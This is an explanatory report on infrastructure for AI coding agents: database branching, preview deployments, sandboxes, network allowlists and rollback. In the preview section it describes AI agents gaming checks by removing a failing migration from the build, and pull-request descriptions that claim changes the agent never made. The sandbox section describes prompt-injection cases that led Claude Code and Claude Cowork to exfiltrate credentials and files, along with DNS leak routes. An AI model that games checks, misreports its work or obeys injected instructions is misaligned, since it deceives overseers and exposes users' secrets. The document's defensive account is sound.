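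Neon scored low because its cloud service allowed only 20 live branches at a time. When the test program requested another and received an error, it counted the step as failed and went on to the next. The scores of 25, 26 and 33 are all close to that cap, so they reflect the cap far more than the speed of Neon's storage. Neon would probably have scored higher if the program had suspended each compute after evaluating its branch, though the program would then have had to wait briefly whenever it returned to one.

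Dolt had no such cap, but slow reads limited it. In the simulation, reads became so slow that Dolt didn't shut down properly when time ran out, and the researchers couldn't tell how far it had got.

### Fast branches or fast reads

Ang and colleagues then ran a smaller version that both systems could finish, and timed each operation. Creating a branch took up to 25 times as long on Neon as on Dolt, and switching to another branch took up to 1,500 times as long. Dolt's reads were 5 to 4,000 times slower than Neon's according to the paper's summary, though the lower end is 2 in its detailed results. The gap was widest for queries that read a range of rows, but Dolt was faster at reading single rows.

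The test conditions account for part of this. The researchers ran Dolt on their own server but used Neon over a network, since they couldn't get its open-source version to work properly. Every request to create or switch a branch on Neon therefore had to go to the company's cloud service. The network also delayed Neon's reads, so the set-up did not contribute to its large lead on range queries.

Neon's total read speed rose almost in proportion to the number of branches busy at once, up to the cap of 20, because each branch had its own compute. Dolt's stopped rising at four branches because all its branches shared one process on one machine. Dolt's design therefore suits an agent that makes hundreds of small attempts, while Neon's suits a few agents that each run long test suites.

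The storage results are harder to interpret because the ranking depended on the task. In software development, Neon's branches used 4.0 GB of extra storage, 43 times Dolt's 93.1 MB. Ang and colleagues suggest that Neon shares data poorly when an agent changes a table's layout and then fills in the new column, as the loyalty tier requires. In data cleaning, where the agents added columns with a default value, Neon used only 4.7 MB and Dolt 94.1 MB. PostgreSQL stores such a default once for the whole table, whereas Dolt writes it into every row.

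Ang and colleagues warn that these figures are reliable only to an order of magnitude. The two systems finished different numbers of steps. Neon also starts measuring storage 15 minutes into a run and then updates the figure hourly, so it can miss branches created and deleted between measurements. For software development, both problems would tend to make Neon's figure too low, because Neon finished only a quarter of the steps. Measurement error is therefore unlikely to explain the 43-fold gap there, though the gap's exact size is unreliable.

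### How many branches agents need

Most development doesn't resemble a search through 1,000 states. The loyalty tier, for example, took three branches. Even in BranchBench's software workload, the program keeps nine out of ten branches after evaluating them, while a programmer would delete most failed attempts. DAPLab, the Columbia group behind the benchmark, acknowledged in May 2026 that production workloads don't yet fully stress these databases, and said that BranchBench is meant to anticipate later ones. It also noted that Neon's cap is a soft limit.

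Neon (2024) gave its default limit as 20 active computes, intended to protect customers from starting more than they meant to. Its November 2026 documentation still has a cap on active computes outside the default branch and says most projects never reach it. Databricks' *Manage projects* lists a default of 20 per project for Lakebase, the same database under Databricks' own brand, and customers can ask for more. Neon projects can have many more branches than active computes, up to 5,000 per project on paid plans.

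The cap applies to each project, so it hardly affects platforms that build applications for many users. These platforms usually give each user or application its own project, and Neon says some manage millions of projects. A platform with 10,000 applications and two live branches for each would stay well below the limit in every project.

SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in January Databricks' own finding that agents created 80 per cent of new databases on Neon, up from 0.1 per cent two years earlier. The figure measures agents' share of new databases, so it doesn't show how many branches of one database an agent needs at the same time for a single task.

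The best argument for thousands of branches is that searching can make agents more successful. Ang and colleagues cite a result in which tree search raised an agent's success rate on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks, from 3.4 to 30.6 per cent. Current models solve far more tasks on the first try, so they may gain less from search, at least on tasks of the same difficulty.

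## A preview environment for every pull request

To see the loyalty tier on the account page, the shop's owner needs the agent's code running somewhere, connected to the database branch that holds the shop's data. A preview environment is a temporary running copy of the application that a hosting service builds automatically for one proposed change and publishes at its own web address. Vercel, a web hosting company, creates one by default for every pull request, and Neon can give each preview its own database branch.

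### From push to teardown

Suppose the agent has finished its work and pushes the branch `worktree-loyalty-tier`. If the shop has connected its Neon project to Vercel, the pull request goes through these steps:

1. Vercel starts a preview deployment, as it does for a push to any branch except the production branch, according to Vercel's *Environments*.
2. Vercel notifies Neon, which creates a database branch named `preview/worktree-loyalty-tier`.
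3. Vercel puts the new branch's connection string into an environment variable, `DATABASE_URL`, for this deployment only. (An environment variable is a named setting outside the source code, so the same code can use different values in different places.)
4. Vercel runs the build command. The owner has added the migration command to it, as Neon recommends, so the build also adds the tier column to the database branch.
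5. Vercel publishes the result at two addresses. One always shows this commit, and the other shows the latest commit on the Git branch.
6. Automated tests open the page in a browser, sign in as a test customer and look for the tier.
7. The owner and colleagues try the page and comment on it. Colleagues who only review don't need a paid seat, because Vercel offers free viewer seats.
8. The owner merges the pull request, and Vercel builds the production version with production's settings.

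Neon keeps one database branch per Git branch, not one per commit. After a second push with another migration, the preview at the first commit's address runs old code on the new tables. A reviewer who compares the two previews may then see errors that neither version has when it runs on its own tables.

The production build in step 8 is also a different build from the one the owner tested. A team can instead make a production build, test it at a temporary address and release it without rebuilding. But Vercel warns that these tests can reach live services and data, because the build uses production's variables.

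When an agent sets up a new Vercel project, the project's first deployment goes to production and uses production's variables, even if the command asks for a preview.

Teardown is often slow. The connection managed by Neon deletes a database branch once its Git branch is gone, but it checks only when someone creates another preview. With the connection managed by Vercel, the database branch lasts until Vercel deletes the deployment, which can take about six months, according to Neon's *Managing Vercel preview branch cleanup*. A short script on GitHub can delete the branch as soon as the pull request closes. Laravel offers its hosting customers full preview environments and removes them automatically when the pull request closes.

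Agents can also block cleanup. Neon doesn't delete a branch that has child branches, so an agent that tries several tier thresholds this way has to delete the extra branches afterwards.

### What a running page adds to unit tests

A preview runs all the pieces of the application together, starting with the migration, while a unit test checks one small piece of code on its own, usually with invented inputs. Pierce's Databricks article *Database Branching in Postgres* recommends a branch for each pull request partly for this reason. If the shop makes the country column compulsory and 4,000 old accounts have no country, the migration fails during the preview build, before anyone merges it.

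Neon creates preview branches from the project's default branch, even when the live site uses a different one, so the choice of default branch determines how realistic the preview data is. If the default branch holds only sample data, every preview does too. This keeps customers' details out of previews, but the migration is no longer tested on the 4,000 incomplete accounts.

A preview also has almost no traffic. A migration that locks the customer table for ten minutes causes no complaints there, though it would stop sign-ups in the live shop. To catch this, the owner has to check how long the migration took.

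A preview environment also lets an agent use the page as a customer would. Coding agents usually work from terminal output, but *From Runnable to Shippable* (2026) points out that whether a web application works also depends on deployment, browser rendering and user interaction, which terminal output alone doesn't capture. According to *WebWorld* (2026), most defects in web code involve appearance or interaction and have no test suite to catch them.

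*NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) illustrates how two agents can divide this work. A web agent changes a title, saves it and reloads the page, but the old title comes back. It sends the coding agent a report with its actions and screenshots. The coding agent revises the code, and the web agent repeats the test with the same expected result. A unit test of the save button could have missed this bug, because the button may send the right request even if the server fails to store the title.

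Such checks can be quick and cheap. In *WatchPoint* (2026), when a first attempt fails, one script inspects the page in a browser while another inspects the application from a terminal. This takes about 15 seconds and adds less than 2 per cent to the coding model's cost. The coding model receives measured facts, such as a layout setting, rather than another model's opinion that the page looks wrong.

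### What previews still share

The loyalty-tier preview has its own code and database, but most applications also depend on other services:

| Part | What usually remains shared | A way to separate it |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-in provider | The list of addresses to which it may return a user | Register the preview's branch address |
| Payments | One test account for all previews | Label each test order with its pull request |
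| Webhooks (messages from other services, such as "payment complete") | One receiving address | Register an address for each preview |
| Queues (lists of jobs for background programs) | One queue, from which any copy may take a job | Give each preview its own queue |
| Object storage (files such as product photos) | The files that database rows refer to | Branch the storage, or allow only reading |
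| Email | The sending account | Use the provider's sandbox mode |
| Scheduled jobs | Often the services that the jobs write to | Switch the jobs off in previews |

Neon can now branch its own sign-in service and object storage along with the database, so each preview has separate user profiles and sessions. If the shop keeps its photos elsewhere, the database branch copies only the references to them. A preview with production's storage key can delete a photo that the live shop still uses.

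One wrong environment variable can undo the isolation. Vercel's *Environment variables* explains that a single value can apply to production, previews and development at once. If the owner set up the email key this way and the database branch contains real addresses, an agent that tests the "welcome to gold" message on 300 accounts will send it to 300 customers. Correcting the variable affects only new deployments, so the owner has to delete the existing preview or cancel the key. Old previews carry the same risk. Vercel's *Retention Policies* notes that a six-month-old preview may still be accessible and its secrets may still work.

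A lesson on Vercel settings, *Configuration and domains*, suggests asking what would happen if the wrong environment used each variable. Previews therefore need a test database, a test payment key and an email provider in sandbox mode. In an example from *A Neon branch per preview*, a preview uses production's connection string, so a teammate who tries out the sign-up page creates a fake account among the real customers.

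Scheduled jobs can also cause problems when old previews keep running them. In *Cron jobs running from Preview Deployments*, Nika reported getting five Slack messages each time a job ran on Convex, a hosted database and backend service. Only one was up to date. The other four came from old previews running old code. Convex's staff suggested using a variable to turn the jobs on only where they should run. Deno also runs scheduled jobs on Git branch deployments.

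Vercel avoids stale jobs by running scheduled jobs only in production, according to its *Managing Cron Jobs*. The shop's nightly recalculation of tiers never runs on schedule in a preview, so a tester has to start it by requesting its URL. In andy-8337's thread *Workaround for CRON jobs on Preview*, a user calls this "a really big conceptual miss", and Vercel replies that hundreds of deployments would each run up compute costs.

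Queued work can also fail because a preview is too well isolated. Upstash runs background workflows by sending requests to the customer's application. If Vercel's access protection is on, it blocks those requests, and a workflow on the preview can't start or finish. The owner has to create a bypass secret and send it with the requests. Without it, an order confirmation, for example, may never arrive, and the agent may look for the fault in its own code.

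### Routing test requests through a shared cluster

A small company can easily copy its whole application for every pull request. A large company may split its application into dozens of services, each a separate program, and would have to start all of them for each full copy. It can instead keep one shared test version running in a cluster (a group of machines managed together) and duplicate only the service that changed.

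Suppose the shop has 30 services and the agent changes only checkout. The team starts a second copy of checkout in the cluster and gives it the label `pr-50`. A test request might then take this route:

1. The tester's browser adds the label to the request, which goes to the shared shopping-cart service.
2. The cart service calls checkout and passes the label on. The cluster's routing software finds a copy of checkout with that label and sends the call there.
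3. The agent's checkout calls the shared payment service, again with the label, in case a later step has to return to checkout.

Requests without the label go to the ordinary checkout, so other testers notice nothing.

Every service has to pass the label on. If the cart service drops it, the request reaches the ordinary checkout and the test can pass without running any of the agent's code. The same problem arises with queues unless each job carries the label and the background programs check it. Code that works in a full copy may therefore need changes before a team can test it this way.

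The services also usually share one database, so a migration for one pull request changes the tables for everyone. Rocicorp describes a similar compromise for Zero, its software that syncs data between a database and users' browsers. Zero doesn't work well with a database branch for every preview, because each database typically needs its own Zero server. Previews can share one staging database instead, but developers must first apply any change to its tables in a form that the old code can still use. The old code will still work with the loyalty tier if the new column is optional. Renaming a column would break the old code, so it is safer to test that change on a separate database branch.

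### The cost of 50 open pull requests

For the small shop, a full preview for each pull request is affordable. The following sum uses the November 2026 prices of Neon's cheaper paid plan and the build rate in Vercel's *Managing Builds*. It assumes that 50 pull requests stay open for a whole month:

| Item | Assumption | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Builds | 10 per pull request, each taking 3 minutes on 4 processor cores | $21.00 |
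| Database branches | 50 previews and production, with 10 branches included | $61.50 |
| Database computes | 10 active hours per preview, with 4 GB of memory | $53.00 |
| Changed data | 1 GB per preview | $17.50 |
| **Total** | | **$153.00** |

This is about $3 per pull request, excluding seats, web traffic and the cost of running the pages. Most of the saving comes from suspending idle databases. If a monitoring script connected to every preview each minute, none of the 50 computes would suspend, and they would cost about $3,870 instead of $53.

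Deleting preview branches late also raises the bill. If the team opens and merges 50 pull requests a month but keeps each database branch for six months, about 300 preview branches accumulate. The branch charge alone rises from $61.50 to $436.50 a month.

The limit on active computes can be a bigger problem than the price. Vercel's Pro plan allows up to 500 deployments at once, but Neon limits how many of the previews' databases can be active. With Lakebase's default limit of 20, only 20 of the 50 previews could connect if all their tests started together. Neon still creates the branches, so the failure appears only when a program tries to connect. The team can avoid it by running the tests in smaller groups.

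Sharing one staging database would save the shop only about $55 a month. Keeping a 4 GB compute running all month costs about $77, while the 50 separate branches, including their use, cost $132 and give the shop a separate place to test every migration.

For the application with 30 services, however, full copies for 50 pull requests mean 1,500 running programs, while routing needs only 80 (30 shared and 50 changed). At an assumed $10 a month for each program, full copies would cost $15,000 a month and routing $800. But if every program could suspend when idle and each preview were in use for ten hours a month, the 1,500 copies would cost only about $205, less than the $300 needed to keep the 30 shared programs running. Routing therefore saves the most when services have to run all the time or take a long time to start.

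### Do previews catch errors in AI-written changes?

No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how many errors previews catch in AI-written changes. The closest evidence comes from *Coding with Eyes* (2026), which compared versions of a coding system with and without visual feedback on the interface it was building. In one comparison, feedback raised the visual quality score from 0.519 to 0.539. The paper calls visual feedback crucial for detecting errors, but this gain is small, and the benefit differed between finding faults and fixing them. The test did not include hosted previews, database branches or human reviewers.

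A preview helps a human reviewer only if someone opens it. Soualhi and Suleiman (2026) analysed 26,999 pull requests from agents and people in *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure*. Among outside contributors without write access to the repository, the odds of human review were 63.7 per cent lower for agents than for people. They also warn that checks can become circular when an agent changes both an application and its deployment setup without human inspection. In the shop, an agent could remove a failing migration from the build command, and the preview would then build successfully.

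Previews are probably most useful for checking claims about visible changes. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) found serious mismatches between description and code in 1.7 per cent of agents' pull requests, and some descriptions claimed changes that the agent had never made. If a description claims to add a loyalty tier to the account page, an owner who opens the preview will notice at once that it is missing, but a missing limit on password attempts would not change how the page looks.

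## Cloud sandboxes that can be snapshotted: E2B and DeltaBox

Before the agent pushes the loyalty-tier code and a preview environment runs it, the agent installs packages, starts test servers and runs scripts. In a worktree, all of this happens on the programmer's own machine. A cloud sandbox moves it to a rented machine that the operator can delete. E2B rents out such sandboxes and lets customers save one with its programs still running, then return to that state later. DeltaBox, a research system from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Huawei, does this fast enough to save the agent's state after every command.

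### Containers, gVisor and microVMs

Programs use system calls to request access to files, memory and the network from the kernel, the core of the operating system. Sandboxes differ mainly in which kernel handles these calls.

A container uses the host's kernel. Linux gives the agent's code a separate set of files and processes and can filter out some system calls, but the host's kernel handles the rest directly. The developers of gVisor, an open-source sandbox, point out that a bug in how the kernel handles any of those calls could give the agent's code control of the host. A tight filter reduces the risk if the operator knows which program will run, but an agent may run almost anything, so its filter has to allow most system calls.

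gVisor puts a second kernel in between. This kernel is an ordinary program, written in the Go language, that intercepts every system call and handles it itself. If the agent's code asks for its own process number, gVisor looks it up in its own table, and the request never reaches the host's kernel. When gVisor does need the host, it makes its own calls from a short permitted list. An attacker has to break both kernels, which share no code. The drawback is that gVisor's developers have to rebuild Linux's features one by one, and a program that needs a missing feature won't work.

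A microVM gives the agent's code its own Linux kernel, inside a boundary that the processor enforces. Conventional virtual machines start slowly and use a lot of memory. Firecracker, the microVM software behind Amazon's Lambda service, starts faster and uses less memory because it leaves out emulated hardware that cloud programs don't need, such as USB ports. It boots a microVM in about 100 milliseconds, and one server can run thousands of them, according to *Firecracker* (2020). The Firecracker process on the host also runs in a restricted sandbox, so an attacker who escapes from the virtual machine still doesn't control the host.

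Anthropic uses different sandbox designs for different products, according to its *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026). Its chat service, claude.ai, runs code in gVisor containers on Anthropic's servers. Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for office work, runs code in a full virtual machine because many of its users can't judge whether a shell command is safe. Claude Code on a programmer's own computer relies on restrictions built into the operating system, with no second kernel. Each Claude Code cloud session gets a new virtual machine running Ubuntu Linux, according to Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments*.

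OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025) described running each Codex agent in its own cloud container. E2B uses Firecracker microVMs. Besides being secure, a virtual machine is easy to snapshot because the software running it can save its whole memory and disk without involving the programs inside.

### A process that remembers a deleted file

Suppose the agent keeps a Python process open in its sandbox. The agent writes a file, `tier_rules.py`, that gives gold status to every customer who has spent more than €500, and loads it into the process. Python now holds the rules in memory and doesn't read the file again.

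The operator then rolls the files back to a checkpoint from before the agent wrote the rules file. The file is gone, but the Python process still has the €500 rule in memory and keeps sorting customers by it. Tests that run in this process pass, but the same code fails on any other machine because the file is missing.

Restoring only the process causes the opposite problem. Its memory then dates from before the rules, while the files on disk are newer. If the process saves an old copy of a file from memory, it overwrites the newer version. Ang and colleagues describe the same kind of mismatch with a database, where a program has outdated information about the database's layout.

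Many agents still restore only files. *DeltaBox* cites SWE-agent and OpenHands, two open-source coding agents that reset the project with Git and lose whatever the running process had in memory. An operator can rebuild the process by restarting it and repeating every earlier command. In DeltaBox's tests this took 14.2 seconds per rollback on average, and copying files accounted for only 4 per cent of that time. Repeating commands is also risky because a command that sent an email could send it again.

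### What an E2B snapshot saves

An E2B snapshot contains the sandbox's files and its memory, including running programs and their variables. E2B briefly pauses the sandbox to take the snapshot, then resumes it. The pause cuts all open connections, such as terminal sessions, so the program that controls the agent has to reconnect.

To roll back, the operator starts a new sandbox from the snapshot, as E2B's *Sandbox snapshots* explains. The rollback leaves the original sandbox unchanged, and it keeps running until someone stops it or it times out. The original is useful for finding out what went wrong, but a background job in it can keep sending requests after the operator thinks the work has been undone.

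E2B suggests taking a snapshot before a risky operation such as a database migration. That works if the database runs inside the sandbox. If the shop's agent is connected to a Neon branch, a new sandbox created from the snapshot connects to a branch that already has the tier column, so the operator has to restore the branch to the same moment as the snapshot. Researchers have also found recovery failures in E2B.

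One snapshot can start many sandboxes, so ten agents can each try a different set of tier thresholds from the same prepared state. But all ten begin with the same secrets and the same "random" values in memory, so two copies could give different orders the same supposedly unique number. AWS's *Working with snapshots* warns customers of Amazon's Firecracker service about this problem and advises generating unique values after the copy has started, using the operating system's source of randomness.

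According to E2B's *Sandbox persistence*, pausing a sandbox saves its files and memory and takes about four seconds per gibibyte of memory, while resuming takes about one second. A sandbox with 8 GiB would therefore take about 32 seconds to pause. E2B can also snapshot the files alone, but a sandbox started from that snapshot has to reboot and loses its running programs. For a fixed starting point, such as a machine with the shop's packages installed, E2B recommends building a template from a script, because sandboxes start faster from templates than from snapshots.

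These delays matter a great deal when an agent searches through dozens of possible fixes and returns to an earlier state after each failure, but hardly at all when it saves its state twice in an afternoon.

### How DeltaBox saves and restores a step

DeltaBox, first published in May 2026, runs inside a Firecracker microVM. It leaves the virtual machine running and saves only the project files and the agent's process.

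DeltaBox keeps the files in layers. The agent writes only to the top layer and reads each file from the highest layer that contains it. Linux's OverlayFS file system already works this way, but its list of layers is fixed once it starts. Changing the list would mean closing every open file and restarting the agent's process, which took between 0.4 and 17 seconds in the tests. DeltaBox modifies OverlayFS so that it can switch layers in 0.19 milliseconds while files stay open.

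For memory, DeltaBox uses fork, which lets a process make a copy of itself. The copy shares the original's memory through copy-on-write.

A checkpoint has five steps:

1. The agent finishes a command and waits for the language model's next instruction. No file is half written.
2. The agent's process forks. DeltaBox freezes the copy and keeps it as a template.
3. DeltaBox makes the top file layer read-only and adds an empty writable layer above it.
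4. In the background, DeltaBox starts writing the changed memory to disk, in case it later has to delete the template to free memory.
5. DeltaBox records the template and the list of layers as a pair. Only then can a rollback use the checkpoint, so a crash halfway through can't produce one that has files but no memory.

If the agent then edits `tier_rules.py`, DeltaBox writes the change to the new layer, copying only the 4 kB blocks that the edit touches. To undo the edit, DeltaBox kills the current process, restores the old list of layers with a fresh writable layer on top, and forks a new process from the template. The new process receives no commands until its files are in place. The template stays frozen, so the agent can return to the same point again.

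A connection to a language model can't survive a fork safely, so a separate process holds it and stays outside the rollback. Forking also copies only one thread of one process, so if the agent has left a test server running, DeltaBox doesn't make a template. It later restores the processes from a copy saved to disk by CRIU, a standard Linux tool for saving running processes.

### 1.86 milliseconds to roll back

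The DeltaBox team tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs in Python projects. The agent used tree search, so it often had to return to earlier states. Each search had 30 rounds, with about 26 checkpoints and 28 rollbacks on average. The team replayed recorded searches on each system:

| System | What it restores | Checkpoint | Rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaBox | Process and project files | 10.83 ms | 1.86 ms |
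| E2B, self-hosted | Whole virtual machine | 1,072 ms | 425 ms |
| CubeSandbox, a similar product | Whole virtual machine | 840 ms | 644 ms |
| CRIU with copied files | Process and project files | 568 ms | 610 ms |
| Copied files and repeated commands | Process and project files | 313 ms | 14,221 ms |

DeltaBox's 10.83 milliseconds of work don't delay the agent, because they happen while it waits for the language model. A rollback took 9.29 milliseconds when DeltaBox had deleted a template and needed to use the copy on disk. Saving and restoring state took 39 to 51 per cent of the total time on E2B and CubeSandbox, but 1 to 2 per cent on DeltaBox.

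DeltaBox is fast partly because each step changes little. On average, a step changed 12.2 per cent of the process's memory and about 0.005 per cent of the file system, or about 100 kB in a sandbox with 2 GB of files.

But the E2B and CubeSandbox versions in the test also saved only the changes, so this can't be the whole explanation. Saving only the changes probably does explain why E2B took about one second here rather than the 32 seconds its documentation implies for 8 GiB. Both systems also have to stop and resume an entire virtual machine. After E2B resumed one, waiting for the agent's first response took up 61 per cent of the rollback time. DeltaBox avoids this wait because its virtual machine never stops.

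DeltaBox also restores less because it leaves the machine running. Its checkpoints don't include files outside the project folder, so a package the agent installs for the whole system is still there after a rollback. A new E2B sandbox wouldn't have it. Parallel attempts in DeltaBox also share one kernel, so an attempt that crashes the kernel stops all the others. On E2B, each attempt normally has its own virtual machine.

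The share of time saved also depends on the model's speed. At the average speeds in the table, E2B spent about 40 seconds per search on checkpoints and rollbacks. This was roughly two-fifths of the total, so the model and its commands must have taken only about two seconds per round. With a slower model that needed 20 seconds per round, the same 40 seconds would be about 6 per cent of the total. DeltaBox therefore helps most with fast models that search widely, and with training, where many sandboxes start from one snapshot.

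Frequent checkpoints also use memory. Without a limit, DeltaBox's memory use grew 4.7-fold within 28 checkpoints, because each frozen template keeps old data that the running process has since changed. DeltaBox can delete templates that the search will never use again. It can also skip checkpoints after read-only commands, which made up 77 per cent of checkpoints in one test, but it then has to rerun those commands when it rolls back to a skipped point.

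A project at Columbia University, Checkpoint-lite, aims to save more than the process and its files. Ang and colleagues plan to save the operating system's state and to use a component's own branches where it has them, so that one checkpoint could include the database to which a Python process is connected. Their preliminary figures cover only the time to save:

| What is saved | Checkpoint-lite | Comparison |
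|---|---|---|
| Files only | 66 ms, whatever their size | 11.21 s for 2 GB with containers |
| 1 GB of memory and files | 1.46 s | 8.84 s with Podman, a container program, and CRIU |

The figures are not directly comparable with DeltaBox's because the teams used different workloads. In both projects, though, saving files takes very little time once copy-on-write replaces full copies, and most of the remaining time is spent on memory.

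### Anything at the other end of a connection

A microVM's boundary doesn't protect anything at the other end of a network connection. If the agent has the password to the shop's live database, it can delete the customer table from inside the sandbox, and restoring the sandbox won't restore the table. After a rollback, the agent can safely repeat some requests, such as package downloads, but resubmitting an order may create a duplicate.

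An open connection can also leak data. In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine setup instructions but included steps to read the colleague's Amazon cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic concluded that only the environment could have reliably prevented this, by blocking the outgoing request or keeping the credentials out of the agent's reach. A rollback can't undo the leak, so the owner has to replace the stolen credentials.

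Products differ widely in how much of the internet an agent can reach by default:

| Product | Default access for the agent |
|---|---|
| E2B | Everything |
| Vercel Sandbox | Everything |
| Claude Code, cloud session | Approved domains, such as package registries and GitHub |
| Claude Code, local sandbox | Nothing until the user approves a domain |
| Codex, cloud task | Nothing once setup has finished |
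| Codex, local sandbox | Nothing |

OpenAI's *Agent internet access* and *Agent approvals & security* describe the defaults for Codex. Vercel and E2B sell general-purpose sandboxes to developers, which may be why they leave the choice about internet access to the customer. An operator also has to check that the setting works, because some test sandboxes have had internet access by mistake.

### How an allowlist works

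A network allowlist lists the destinations a sandbox may contact. A proxy or firewall outside the sandbox checks each connection against it, so the agent can't change the rules from inside. Anthropic explains that in Claude Code's local sandbox, the check also covers any script or program the agent starts.

E2B's *Internet access* describes several gaps in this kind of check:

- E2B can check a domain name only for ordinary web traffic. PostgreSQL normally uses a different port, so the shop's owner has to allow its database by numerical address, which may change.
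- Many websites share servers. Allowing one site on a content delivery network can open a path to others.
- Once a list includes any domain, E2B also allows a public name server, which turns domain names into addresses. An agent can leak small amounts of data by putting them in the names it looks up. Vercel's strictest mode blocks these lookups as well.
- A blocked connection can look open from inside the sandbox. An agent may conclude that the remote server is broken and waste time trying to fix it.

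A correct allowlist can still allow too much. Claude Cowork has to contact Anthropic's own servers to work, so its list included them. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could carry hidden instructions and the attacker's own access key. Claude followed the instructions and used the key to upload the user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy let the upload through because the destination was on the list.

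Anthropic now says that allowing a domain grants access to every function available there. It fixed the problem with a proxy that accepts only requests carrying the session's own token. For the shop, allowing the payment company's domain means allowing charges and refunds as well as lookups. If the company serves test and live accounts from the same domain, the allowlist can't block one without blocking the other, so the only protection is to give the agent a test key.

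Restricting what the agent can do at each destination is safer. Claude Code's cloud sessions send GitHub traffic through a separate proxy, which keeps the real GitHub token outside the virtual machine and lets the agent push only to the branch it is working on. E2B can add a password to requests after they leave the sandbox, so the agent can use a service without seeing or leaking its password. The agent can still misuse the service, because E2B adds the password to harmful requests too.

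### What restrictions cost

When Codex launched in 2025, its cloud agents had no internet access. OpenAI now lets users turn access on, but warns of leaked secrets and malicious software. By default, a setup script installs packages with full internet access, and the connection then closes. If the shop's agent finds halfway through a task that it needs another package, it can't download one. Someone has to change the setup and start again, or the agent has to write its own replacement.

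A list of approved domains avoids that problem but causes others. With the default list in Claude Code's cloud sessions, the loyalty-tier agent can install common packages, but it can't call the payment company's test service or read the email provider's instructions unless those domains are on the list or the owner adds them. Logging in to Amazon's cloud through a browser doesn't work. The sessions also have no dedicated store for secrets, and any command the agent runs can read a password that the owner puts in an environment variable.

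Even the strictest network setting, "None", leaves some routes open. GitHub still works through its own proxy. Connectors, which link Claude to services such as email or calendars, also still work because their traffic goes through Anthropic's servers. If the owner has enabled a connector that can send email, the agent can still email customers unless the owner removes that connector.

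## What rollback restored in five agent systems

Restoring a whole machine undoes an agent's work thoroughly, but many agents offer something simpler. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Cline have an undo command for files. Agent frameworks such as LangGraph save a task's progress so it can resume from an earlier point. In August 2026, Wu and colleagues rolled back 1,735 agent runs on five systems. In most runs, the restored state was inconsistent, either internally or with the outside world.

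### Claude Code's rewind

Claude Code saves a checkpoint each time the user sends a prompt. To go back, the user types `/rewind`, picks an earlier prompt and restores the code, the conversation or both. Claude Code keeps file snapshots for a session's 100 most recent checkpoints and deletes them about 30 days after the session last saved one, according to Anthropic.

Claude Code makes these snapshots by copying a file before one of its own editing tools changes it, so it usually misses changes made in any other way. Suppose the loyalty-tier agent does four things after one prompt:

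1. It uses its editing tool to add the tier to the account page. The new code calls a function by a new name, `loadCustomer`.
2. It runs a shell command, `sed -i`, that gives the function this new name in 12 other files.
3. It runs the migration, which adds the tier column to a local test database.
4. It runs a command that installs a package.

Rewinding restores only the account page. The page now calls the function by its old name, which no longer exists, so the application may work worse than before the rewind. The column and the package also remain. If the editing tool had also changed one of the 12 files, Claude Code would have a copy of that file and could restore it.

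Rewind also leaves most edits by subagents in place and skips links to other files. Anthropic says that before version 2.1.216, rewind followed these links and could overwrite or delete the linked files. It advises users to keep using Git for permanent history. A recent commit would let the shop's programmer recover the 12 files.

### Hidden repositories in Cline and Hermes

Cline, a coding agent that runs inside a code editor, saves more. According to Cline's *Checkpoints*, after every file edit or command, the agent commits the whole project to a Git repository separate from the user's. Restoring a checkpoint would bring back all 13 files in the example, as well as files that the user's repository doesn't track. On very large projects, these commits can use a lot of storage and slow the agent down.

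Cline says that with checkpoints the cost of a mistake "drops to nearly zero", so users can let the agent act without approving each step. This is fair for mistakes inside the project folder, but the hidden repository that holds the checkpoints doesn't contain the test database, system packages or running programs.

Hermes, a general-purpose agent from Nous Research, also uses a hidden repository but takes fewer snapshots. According to *Checkpoints and /rollback*, it takes one before writing a file or running a command on a list of destructive commands, such as `rm` and `sed -i`. It takes at most one snapshot per folder in each turn of the conversation and leaves out files larger than 10 MB. A Python script that rewrites files isn't on the list, so Hermes may have no snapshot from just before the script ran.

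Hermes tries to protect the user's own edits during a rollback by skipping any file that differs from the version its editing tools last wrote. As a result, it also skips files that the agent changed with shell commands. The user can ask for a full restore, but this also overwrites the user's own edits. Hermes takes another snapshot before it restores anything, so the user can reverse a bad rollback.

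Hermes now leaves checkpoints off by default. Nous Research explains that the snapshots take up space and that "most users never use /rollback".

### LangGraph saves the workflow

LangGraph, made by the company LangChain, lets a developer lay out an agent's work as a series of steps. For the shop, these might be to check a supplier's invoice, ask the owner for approval, pay, and file the receipt. After each round of steps, LangGraph saves the messages, the intermediate results and the list of steps to run next, according to LangChain's *Checkpointers*. It doesn't save the files a step has changed.

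These checkpoints are mainly for resuming interrupted work. If the program crashes after the owner has approved the invoice, it can resume without asking again. A developer can also go back to an older checkpoint, but LangGraph then runs every later step again. LangChain's *Use time-travel* warns that calls to the model and to outside services "fire again and may return different results". Going back to the approval step could therefore lead to another payment.

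CrewAI, another framework, saves similar information after each completed task. The table compares what these systems restore, together with E2B's snapshots of a whole sandbox:

| What the agent did | Claude Code | Cline | Hermes | LangGraph and CrewAI | E2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited a project file with its own tool | Restored | Restored | Restored | Not restored | Restored |
| Changed a project file with a shell command | Usually not restored | Restored | Needs a full restore | Not restored | Restored |
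| Installed a system package or started a server | Not restored | Not restored | Not restored | Not restored | Restored |
| Continued the conversation | User's choice | User's choice | Latest turn only | Restored | Restored if stored in the sandbox |
| Sent an email | Not restored | Not restored | Not restored | Not restored | Not restored |

### Old files and a newer conversation

Claude Code and Cline let the user restore the files and keep the conversation. This is useful when an attempt failed but the discussion was productive, because the agent can take the failure into account. But the conversation still describes the work that the rollback removed, so the agent may treat a deleted function as finished. Hermes can cause the same confusion when the user hasn't chosen to keep the conversation, because it removes only the latest turn even if the user restores files from five turns ago.

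Restoring both the files and the conversation avoids the confusion, but the agent may then repeat its mistake. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) restores both to the same moment, then adds a short note from the agent about what went wrong. In tests with two OpenAI models on 82 long engineering tasks, agents completed more tasks this way than when they carried on from the failed state or started again from the beginning with notes. The team designed both the system and the tasks, so the size of the benefit may differ elsewhere.

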